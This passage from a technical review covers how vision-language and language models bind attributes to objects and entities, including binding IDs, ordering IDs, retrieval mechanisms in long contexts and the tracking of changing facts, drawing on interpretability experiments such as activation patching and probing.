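In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models build object codes from shared parts. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and four shapes and compared the vectors for all 16 combinations. If the codes share parts, the vector for a red L should be somewhat similar to those for a red T and a green L. If each combination has a separate code, it should resemble neither. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. In both patterns each combination resembles itself, which helps to explain why the second also correlates fairly well. Two other open models also fitted the first pattern better.

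They then measured attention while the model searched for a target among 49 other objects. The model attended more to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to objects that shared neither. This would be expected if the model searches for a green T by matching "green" and "T" separately.

As a remedy, they trained Qwen2.5-VL to deal with objects one at a time, writing each object's coordinates, then its colour and shape, before answering. They trained a comparison model to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target, even when its combination of colour and shape had not been a target in training. When the test images contained several targets, which should make the search easier, only the model that wrote coordinates remained accurate. This suggests that the comparison model had learned a shortcut from the training images.

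In the counting task, both models were trained on images with up to 10 objects and tested on images with 11 to 15. The pointing model generalised well, but the direct model's accuracy fell to zero on larger counts. The counting result is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct model never had to give an answer above 10 in training and may simply have avoided such numbers.

The coordinates seem to matter. Performance was best when they came immediately before each description, and worse when the model wrote dots in their place or gave the description first. A longer prompt did not close the gap for the direct model. Haputhanthri and colleagues also looked inside Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. Its attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one,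 the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. The written coordinates therefore accompany a real search inside the model.

These experiments are good evidence that pointing can prevent interference in small open models on artificial scenes. On photographs of people, the pointing model generalised better to larger counts, but both models had difficulty even with the counts they had trained on.

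### Current models and the remaining errors

Some small models still fail as older ones did. In *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues had 1,250 people and three lightweight models from 2025 search for a yellow square or cube among up to 255 other objects. The models were wrong less than 5 percent of the time when the target had a unique colour. When only the target's combination of features was unique and the other objects were of three kinds, the models were wrong on 40 to 50 percent of the largest displays, where guessing would produce a 50 percent error rate.

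The direction of the errors shows whether they look like binding failures. A model that ignored binding would answer "yes" to any display of yellow circles and blue squares. Zhang and colleagues found that models in that condition almost always detected a real target but also reported an absent one more than half the time on the largest displays. In another condition, with blue squares, yellow circles and textured yellow squares, the models tended to miss real targets in the 3D scenes, which mixing up colours and shapes doesn't explain. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a related distinction between reporting an object that isn't there, which need not involve a binding error, and giving an attribute to the wrong object.

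By mid-2026, the problem had mostly disappeared in larger models. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50 percent of the time and o4-mini 54 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both reached 98 percent. Each figure comes from only 50 images, but the gap is far too large to be noise. The weaker models' errors were almost all failures to report a red T that was present, so here too they had not simply combined the red of one letter with the shape of another.

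Wick also recorded how many tokens the models wrote in their reasoning before answering. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each added letter, as if it were searching through the letters. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in total and was just as accurate. The task therefore does not require a written step-by-step search, although the model may still do something similar internally.

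The newest models make few errors even on images chosen to be difficult for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, each easy for people but answered wrongly by at least one earlier model. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires binding colours to letters. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of all the questions correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4 percent.

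The models were less consistent. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On the visual sets, the estimated rate was 90.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 69.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models. The largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Attributes given to the wrong object were not a separate category, so we can't tell how many of these errors come from binding. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16 percent of the failed cases, which suggests trouble with separating objects. More reasoning raised consistency by an average of only 1.9 points on counting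 and 4.9 on identifying colours. Such small gains might suggest that the remaining errors don't come from interference that a serial search could remove, but ordinary written reasoning may not direct attention to one object at a time as pointing does.

Li and colleagues suggest that better training could fix binding failures without object slots. The evidence mostly supports this. Pretrained vision transformers learn to group patches, Qwen2-VL learned to index objects by location, and newer models find conjunctions that GPT-4o missed. However, nobody outside the companies that build the best models can check whether those models improved through training alone or also through design changes. Researchers have traced the mechanisms in detail only in much smaller models, where the index becomes less reliable when objects share features.

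## Binding IDs: how language models tag entities and attributes

Qwen2-VL can look up an object's colour by its location in the image. People in a written story have no image location, so a language model needs another way to track which attribute belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts such as "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". Its weights may store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text connects Bob with Thailand, so the model must represent this pairing in its activations.

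### The hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, and attaches it to both the entity and the attribute. The first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1. In the simplest version, the model adds the ID to the content as a vector:

- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)
- France: f_A(France) + b_A(0)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)
- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

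Here f is the content vector and b is the ID vector. Entities (E) and attributes (A) may use different vectors for the same ID. The ID vector doesn't depend on the content, so the first country gets b_A(0) whether it is France or Italy. When the question is about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches Bob's.

This scheme uses addition, but it avoids the superposition catastrophe because each token has its own vector. The IDs alone would not prevent it, because if the two countries' vectors were added together, the sum would be the same whichever country had which ID.

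### Factorizability and position independence

The hypothesis predicts that all the information the model uses about the first country is in the activations at that country's token. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They tested it on LLaMA-30b by patching activations between two texts at all layers. Suppose the second text puts Carol in the capital of Italy. Copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" should make the model answer "Rome" for Alice and leave its answer for Bob unchanged. Copying Carol's activations over Alice's as well should make the model answer "Rome" for Carol and leave it unable to answer where Alice lives.

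The results matched these predictions. After the researchers replaced both the entity and the attribute, the model spread its probability about evenly over the possible answers when asked about the original person. The activations at "Italy" came from a text where Italy belonged to Carol, yet the model paired them with Alice, so its answers did not depend on any information about Carol in those activations. The researchers kept all later activations fixed, although those after "France" would normally change too. The experiment therefore shows how the model stores a pairing, but not how it constructs one.

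Factorizability would also hold if the model paired each name with the nearest country, so Feng and Steinhardt tested a second prediction, position independence. If it holds, moving an activation to another place in the text should not change the pairing. This test works in LLaMA because the model applies position information inside attention at every layer instead of adding it to the residual stream, so one can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until the names had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries.

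If position determined the pairing, the answers would have reversed completely. Swapping the names had almost no effect, and swapping the countries had only a small one, because the model gave a higher probability to whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias separate from binding and correct for it when they calculate accuracy. The model could still assign the IDs by order of mention when it first processes the text, as Zhou (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*.

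Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that a model with both properties must use binding IDs:

1. By factorizability, the activations at "France" from any text where it is the first country will work as the first country in any other text. What matters about them therefore depends only on the content, France, and the number of the pair, 0. Call them A(France, 0).
2. In the original text, replace the activations for the two countries with A(Thailand, 0) and A(France, 1). By factorizability, the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.
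3. Swap the apparent positions of these two sets of activations. France is now back in Alice's sentence and Thailand in Bob's, but by position independence the model still places Alice in Bangkok.
4. Each country is where it was in the original text, and only the numbers differ. The numbers must therefore determine the pairing, so they function as IDs.

The argument requires both properties to hold exactly, but the experiments show that they hold only approximately. The argument also doesn't establish that the ID is a separate vector that the model adds to the content.

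### Exchanging the IDs

To test whether the model adds the ID, one would like to extract the ID vectors. They can't be measured on their own, because every activation also contains content. But if the same country appears once in the second pair and once in the first, subtracting the two activations cancels the content:

[f_A(France) + b_A(1)] − [f_A(France) + b_A(0)] = b_A(1) − b_A(0) = Δ_A

Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ_A by averaging the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples, which cancelled out the content of particular countries. They estimated Δ_E for the names the same way.

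Adding Δ_A to the activation at "France" gives f_A(France) + b_A(1), and subtracting it at "Thailand" gives f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0). Alice still has ID 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Swapping the IDs of Alice and Bob instead should have the same effect. Swapping the IDs of both the people and the countries should restore the original answers, because Alice and France then share ID 1.

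The table shows the IDs after each exchange and how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answer.

| IDs exchanged | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

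Like the exchange of location indices in Qwen2-VL, this intervention changes only the pairing. If it had merely damaged the representations, the model would have picked between the two answers at random and scored about 0.5. Damage also would not easily explain why a second intervention reversed the effect of the first. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with accuracy at 0.97 or above in every condition.

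The exchanged IDs also affect further reasoning. In a harder task, the question gave LLaMA-65b extra facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asked which colour a person from the text likes. Without intervention, accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 after one exchange, but was 0.71 and 0.77 after both. The low figures are about what we would expect if the model used the exchanged pairing and made its usual number of mistakes.

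These texts give each person only one attribute. If Alice was born in one city and lives in another, an ID for Alice alone doesn't distinguish the two cities. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer texts that include such cases. They found that in the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an attribute's activation encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the corresponding directions. The researchers moved an attribute's activation across this grid, and the model was most likely to answer with that attribute when the activation was in the cell for the queried entity and relation. Disturbing these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect.

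### The geometry of the ID space

A model might have a fixed list of separate IDs, or it might be able to use any point in a continuous space. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt first gave two pairs the same ID by subtracting Δ_E and Δ_A from the second pair, which reduced LLaMA-13b's accuracy to chance. They then added a new offset to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. Each offset was a weighted sum of the difference vectors from ID 0 to ID 1 and from ID 0 to ID 2.

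Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two offsets were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for offsets well outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs, including those with negative weights. So the model can use IDs that it doesn't normally produce, as long as they are distinct enough. Random vectors don't work, so the useful IDs seem to occupy a limited subspace.

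Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare the IDs, since attention scores each pair of tokens with a product of their vectors. Later work supports this, but shows that the heads use other information too. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1-8B texts that placed nine objects in labelled boxes, then asked it where one of the objects was. In heads that attended to the correct box, they found a component of two or three dimensions that matched the queried object's place in the list with the box's place. Swapping this component between two boxes shifted some of the attention from one to the other. To shift most of it, they also had to swap a second component, which depended on the object's identity.

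### Scale and transfer between tasks

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. To compare the models, they used texts with three entity-attribute pairs and gave each entity the next one's ID, with the third receiving the first's. Larger models' answers followed this shift more reliably. Feng and Steinhardt take this as evidence that representations can become easier to interpret as models grow. However, their tests used only a few entities, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

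The IDs also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the ID differences in the capitals task and replaced them with differences estimated from other tasks. The table shows LLaMA-30b's accuracy with three pairs, where guessing would give 0.33.

| Source of the ID differences | Kind of text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Each person's country in a separate sentence | 0.88 |
| Parallel | All the people first, then all their countries | 0.87 |
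| Fruits | The food each person likes | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The colour of each shape | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A description of each person's work | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | – | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.31 |

The parallel texts show that the IDs don't depend on the name and country being in the same sentence. The shapes task treats the colour as the entity and the shape as the attribute, so the IDs aren't specific to people either. Biographies transferred worst, probably because each attribute was about a sentence long, so no single token held all of it. Apart from biographies, the model seems to use much the same IDs whatever it is pairing.

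### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt got a different result with a question format that listed two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", before a film review that the model had to classify. The model therefore had to bind each letter to its option before it processed the review. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

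Feng and Steinhardt compared a prompt with the options "C: Negative, A: Positive" with one that had "A: Negative, C: Positive". "Negative" comes first in both, so under the binding ID hypothesis its activations should contain the same content and the same ID, and copying them from one prompt to the other should not change the answers. But copying the activations at the end of each line, from the word piece "ative" and the whitespace after it, was enough to reverse almost all the answers. These activations must therefore have contained the letter as well as the option. They call this direct binding, because the model stores the letter and the option together instead of giving them a shared label.

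The experiment changed the model as well as the question format, so it isn't clear that the format causes direct binding. More recently, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Immediately after the last option, a probe could decode which option in the list the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without retraining the probe, it still identified the right place in the list but not the right letter. The letter became decodable only just before the answer. These models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter later. However, the question came before the options, so the models could evaluate each option as they read it, which tulu-13b could not do.

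### What makes the mechanism emerge

Nobody designed these models to use binding IDs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines whether such mechanisms come from the design of transformers or from the training data. It builds on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which reported attention heads in Llama3-70B that convert tokens to abstract variables.

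Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt contained an example of the form ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new sequence, which the network had to complete by the same rule. For the prompt "dog cup cup, pen hat", the answer is "hat". To test whether a network represented the rule abstractly, they averaged its activations at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the answer for the opposite rule.

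With the architecture of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the flip rate increased with the diversity of the training data:

- **Number of examples:** It was near 0 percent with 200 examples and 100 percent with 100,000 or more.
- **Number of different tokens:** It was 0 percent with 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100, and close to 100 percent with 500 or more.
- **Number of rules:** With 100 tokens, it rose from 5 percent with two rules to 95 percent with ten.
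- **Tokens restricted to one role:** It was 98 percent when any token could serve as A or B, but near 0 percent when every token had always had the same role in training. Li and Webb reversed these roles in the test.

Networks trained on less diverse data sometimes learned shortcuts. When each token always had the same role, a network could reach nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts by memorizing each token's role. Networks trained with only 50 or 100 different tokens also solved the task without the abstract mechanism at first, but developed it after much longer training. A much smaller transformer trained with 50 tokens skipped this early stage. Its flip rate was already 96 percent when its accuracy first levelled off, compared with 0 percent for the larger transformer.

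The flip rate stayed at about 90 percent or above when Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help with abstraction, such as the separate maps for queries, keys and values. Even a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, reached 100 percent, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

They then trained networks on a binding task with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". This time they intervened at the final name, subtracting the average activation for questions about the first pair and adding the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. They estimated these averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The intervention flipped the answer 23 percent of the time with five different tokens and nearly 100 percent of the time with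 larger vocabularies. The flip rate fell from 100 to 44 percent when every token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training. The transformer and the plain network both reached 100 percent.

This is good evidence that diverse data leads networks to represent which pair a question is about, independently of the particular tokens. It is weaker evidence for binding IDs in Feng and Steinhardt's sense, because Li and Webb intervened only at the question and did not swap labels on the entities and attributes. Each prompt also had the same five positions, and the plain network reads the whole prompt as one vector. It could therefore compare the last token with the first and third and then output the second or fourth, without tagging anything. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how such a network implements the mechanism.

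A large vocabulary isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts. For *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, drawn from 216 colours and 216 shapes. It learned to rely on positions in the list and got only 37.2 percent right on longer lists. Further training that included images of the shapes made it match items by content instead and raised its accuracy on the longer text lists to 69.5 percent. Exposing the model to a wider range of positions in text alone raised accuracy to 57.5 percent, which suggests that varied layouts explain part of the gain from images.

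Other researchers have found that binding emerges in stages. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to trace chains of assignments such as w = j, j = k, k = 2. It first guessed numbers at random, then favoured numbers from the first lines of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain with over 99.9 percent accuracy. The final mechanism left the shortcut in place and overrode it when necessary. Zhou found that in OLMo-2-7B, a full-sized language model, the representation of a question initially depended on the person it named. By 42 billion tokens of training, it depended instead on where in the text the relevant fact appeared.

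### What a probe for "France" can show

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect France from the activations at the country's token. Under the binding ID hypothesis, its score is

w·f_A(France) + w·b_A(k) + c

where w and c are the probe's weights and bias, and k is the ID. A good probe for France must give a positive score whether France is in the first pair or the second, so the ID must have little influence on its output. If the researcher exchanges the IDs of France and Thailand, such a probe still detects France at the same token, but the model now places Alice in Bangkok.

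A probe trained to detect "Alice lives in France" may learn to detect France with ID 0 instead, if Alice comes first in all the training texts. It would then give a false positive for a text where Bob lives in France and Alice, mentioned second, lives in Thailand, because "France" again has the activation f_A(France) + b_A(0). The activation may also contain some trace of the nearby name, which a different probe could decode, but factorizability implies that the model doesn't rely on this trace to answer the question.

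To recover the model's pairing, the researcher must read the ID at "France" and find the name with the matching ID. She needs to learn which entity IDs correspond to which attribute IDs, because b_A(0) and b_E(0) may point in different directions, so the most similar vector may not be the match. Propositional probes use the binding subspace to match them. With direct binding, the activations at the option contain its letter, so a probe there could read both the option and the letter.

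## Retrieval in longer contexts: order, names and changing facts

Feng and Steinhardt showed that language models use tags to pair entities with attributes, but their experiments do not establish what a tag encodes. The texts they used also contained only a few pairs, and none of the facts changed.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes. One list began "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ended with the prompt "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the prompt and looked for the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers, the main direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters. They call this representation of a box's place in the list an ordering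 ID.

Moving the first box's activation one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map". Some steps repeated an answer or skipped one, because each ordering ID covers a range of the direction instead of a single point. On average, though, the second object became most likely after about one step, the third after about two, and so on.

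Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encoded the order of the boxes or the number of preceding words by putting filler phrases of different lengths before the list. An activation's position along the direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

A further test shows that an ordering ID is not in itself a binding. It used lists in which nothing connected the objects with the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The first object and the first box still had similar positions along the direction, as did later pairs. A researcher who paired entities and attributes by ordering ID alone would therefore wrongly infer that the apple is in Box E.

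Zhou found that the models counted facts, not names. In test texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, the activation at the last token resembled the usual one for a second fact more than the usual one for a third fact in 96 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Zhou also averaged the change in this activation when a question switched from one fact to another, then added that average to the activation for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended fact 84 percent of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 36 percent. Using the change measured on the new list itself raised all three above 90 percent. The average keeps only what the lists have in common, so the gap suggests that Gemma and Llama also rely on something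 specific to each list.

Even where order matters, a probe can find the wrong representation of it. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a preliminary blog post by jackransome, reports that linear probes on Qwen3-14B read a person's ordering ID from the name with 98 percent accuracy. But swapping the probes' three main directions between two names did not change the model's answers. The author then used gradient descent to search for three directions that would change the answers when swapped. Swapping the directions it found flipped the answer in 86 percent of new prompts, and the names were again arranged by order along them. The model apparently had two representations of order at the same token, and the probes found the one that did not affect this task.

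### Position, name and pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* argues that order is one of three things a model uses to find an answer. For example, a model might be given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie.

- The positional mechanism works out that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the person from the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word "pie" and retrieves the person from it.
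- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to Ann herself. The model attaches this pointer to "pie" when it first reads the clause, picks it up again when "pie" appears in the question, and follows it back to "Ann".

The reflexive mechanism works around a limit of the architecture. Attention only carries information forwards, so the activation at "Ann" can't contain the word "pie", which comes later. A search for "pie" therefore can't find "Ann" directly. If the question is what Ann loves, the lexical mechanism works, because the activation at "pie" can contain the name "Ann".

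All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers copied the activation at the last token from one text into another:

| Clause | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

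Without intervention, the answer to the original question is "tea". If the copied activation carries "second clause", the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original text. If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the model had already retrieved the word and the researchers had copied the word itself. To test this, they changed Ann's food in the second text to "cod", which does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. At the usual layer, the activation must have contained a pointer that needed a matching word in the text.

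### Longer lists

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined almost all of Gemma-2-2B's answers at the start and end of the list, but only about 20 percent in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one that the copied position indicated, so the model's information about position was approximate. The mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 clauses to 20. This explains why earlier work with two or three pairs found little sign of the other mechanisms.

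In the middle, the model relied mainly on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms instead. Their relative importance depended on the answer's position in its clause. When clauses had three entities, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first, mainly on the lexical one if it came last, and on both if it came second. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

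The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each bracket is 1 if the clause matches and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_lex and w_ref depend on where l and r are in the list. The formula therefore boosts only the exact clauses l and r, but spreads the boost for p over nearby clauses.

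They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers after interventions and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations of p, l and r. The average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability on clause p scored 0.44, and one that treated every clause as equally likely scored 0.50. Much of the full formula's advantage over these two comes from the blur, since the bell curve alone, without the other two mechanisms, scored about 0.76. The 0.95 is also for averaged probabilities on one kind of text, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers.

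When the researchers put about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for every clause in the first half of the list except the first. They suggest that this may be why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The two components that Lee and colleagues exchanged in Llama's attention heads correspond to the positional and lexical mechanisms. Zhou found that the typical activations for later facts lie closer together than those for earlier ones, so a small error is enough to move the activation from one later fact to its neighbour. This would produce the near misses in *Mixing Mechanisms*.

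Even with several mechanisms, recall breaks down at some length. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 30 open models lists of pairs and asked about one pair. They measured the list length at which a model's accuracy fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. This length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list tested. It was between 3 and 6 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion reached 24. Training therefore seems to matter as well as size, although the study did not examine which mechanisms the models used.

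### Entities with several attributes

Order of mention identifies a clause, but an entity may have several attributes. Dai and colleagues (2026) described a grid in which an entity number and a relation number together define each attribute's cell. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Austin and Berlin are both in cells for the second entity, Austin under the first relation and Berlin under the second.

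To find out how a model selects a cell, they used prompts such as "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to", which give one example and leave the relation unstated. The model must take the relation from "Phoenix" and the entity from "Jose". When they shifted the relation number at the example, the original answer became less likely and the attribute in the next cell became more likely. Shifting the entity number at the queried name had the corresponding effect. The model can therefore get the two numbers from different words and combine them.

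This account agrees with the order account that both numbers follow the order in which the text introduces entities and relations, not simply word order. For example, if the text gives Sean's birthplace before his home but reverses the two for Jose, Jose's birthplace still largely keeps the number of the first relation.

The relation number reflects meaning as well as order. When two relations had similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", their attributes had similar places in the grid. Attributes with dissimilar relations, such as "hates being", were further away. If the number reflected only order, "works as" and "serves as" would be as distinct as any other two relations.

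Zhou's results also point to two coordinates. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the activation at the question depended both on which fact the question was about and on whether it asked who loves or who is loved. But the accounts differ on whether the first coordinate is based on the order of entities or the order of facts. In a text that makes two statements about Sean and then two about Jose, Jose is the second entity but his facts are the third and fourth. Zhou's main lists had one fact per name, so they can't show which order a model uses in such a text.

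### Facts that change

In all these texts, a pairing stays true once the text has stated it. But if someone moves an object to another box, a model could either update its representation of every box immediately or keep the original pairings and work out the change when it has to answer a question.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using texts that described seven boxes and gave instructions to put in, remove or move objects. Each text ended with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of probes at the last token, one to identify where every object was and the other to identify which objects were in the queried box. For objects that the text mentioned, the first set was right less than 30 percent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 12 percent. The second set was right almost 90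 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than keeping an updated state. Probes at the box numbers in the instructions tested whether the model stores each box's contents at the latest mention of that box. They found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and most of the objects they predicted were not there. If the model worked through the changes one layer at a time, the earlier contents of the queried box would become decodable in earlier layers than the final contents, but they did not.

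A failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent. These models also did the task badly in the format the researchers probed. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's exact contents after one change only 13 percent of the time, even excluding empty boxes. A model that tracked the boxes well might have kept an updated state.

The mechanism differed between instructions. The model handled instructions to put an object in a box much like the original description, and used the same directions to encode order in both. When an instruction removed an object, the model added a "removed" tag to the object's token in that instruction. Erasing this tag made the model list the object again. Probes could decode the removal even more accurately from the box number, but erasing it there had no effect on the answer.

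A probe could therefore read "the pill is no longer in Box 0" from the box number, even though the model used a tag that means "no pill anywhere". Tang and colleagues predicted that this tag would make the model omit objects that were still in a box, and tested three cases. The table shows how often the model omitted them.

| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. | 84% | 49% |
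| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. | 56% | 27% |
| Object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The first case is ambiguous, since a person might assume the instruction named the wrong box by mistake. The second is clearer evidence of a binding failure, because the model should remove only one of the two pills. Erasing the tag at the object's token restored the missing object in 59 to 74 percent of the failures in these two cases. It did so less often in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

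Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps. A text puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. If the original binding IDs are 0, 1 and 2, a model can answer without changing any of them. It starts from R's ID, 0, uses 1 instead because of the swap, and retrieves the object that originally had ID 1, the sock.

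Patching experiments supported this account. Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from its first mention, not through an updated representation of Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer for the queried box, while patching the last token before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. So the model records something about the swap before it processes the question, but resolves most of it afterwards.

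Oh and Demberg then identified a set of attention heads that carry out these steps. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to pick the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size. The heads that select the address appear to match binding IDs. Attention moved to the other pair when the researchers either changed the ID used for the lookup or swapped the IDs in the text. It stayed roughly where it was when they made both changes, as matching predicts. In two Llama models, the two changes did not cancel out, so the evidence for matching is weaker there.

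Oh and Demberg say that their findings agree with those of Tang and colleagues, although the word "rebinding" may suggest otherwise. Both studies found that the original pairings remain and that the model applies the change mostly when it answers. The swap study also partly addresses the concern about weak models, because Gemma-2-9B picked the right object every time and still showed no sign of a fully updated state.

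Removal marks an object, whereas a swap redirects the search from one box to another. This difference in mechanism may reflect the wording of the instructions. The removal instruction names the object, but "swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only boxes, so there is no object token to mark.

Neither study shows how a model would handle a chain of dependent swaps. If the rabbit starts in R, R and S swap contents, and then S and T do, finding what is in T means tracing back from T to S and then from S to R. The second step depends on the result of the first, so a model can't do both in parallel. Oh and Demberg added a second swap only as a distraction, and their main results come from a single swap.

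### Probing an outdated binding

A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens. If a story says that the key is in the drawer and later that Alice moved it to a box, the activation at "drawer" is the same as it would be if the key never moved. A probe that reads "the key is in the drawer" from that token will keep doing so after the move. Training can't fix this, because the activation contains no information about whether the fact is still true.

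Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, measured the effect in eight models, using dialogues in which a user changes a request, such as a booking date. Probes chose between the old and new values, so chance was 50 percent. They still identified the old value 87 to 90 percent of the time at the original mention, and identified the new value 89 to 94 percent of the time at the new mention. But at the last token before the model acted, probes trained to pick the current value were right only 48 to 58 percent of the time.

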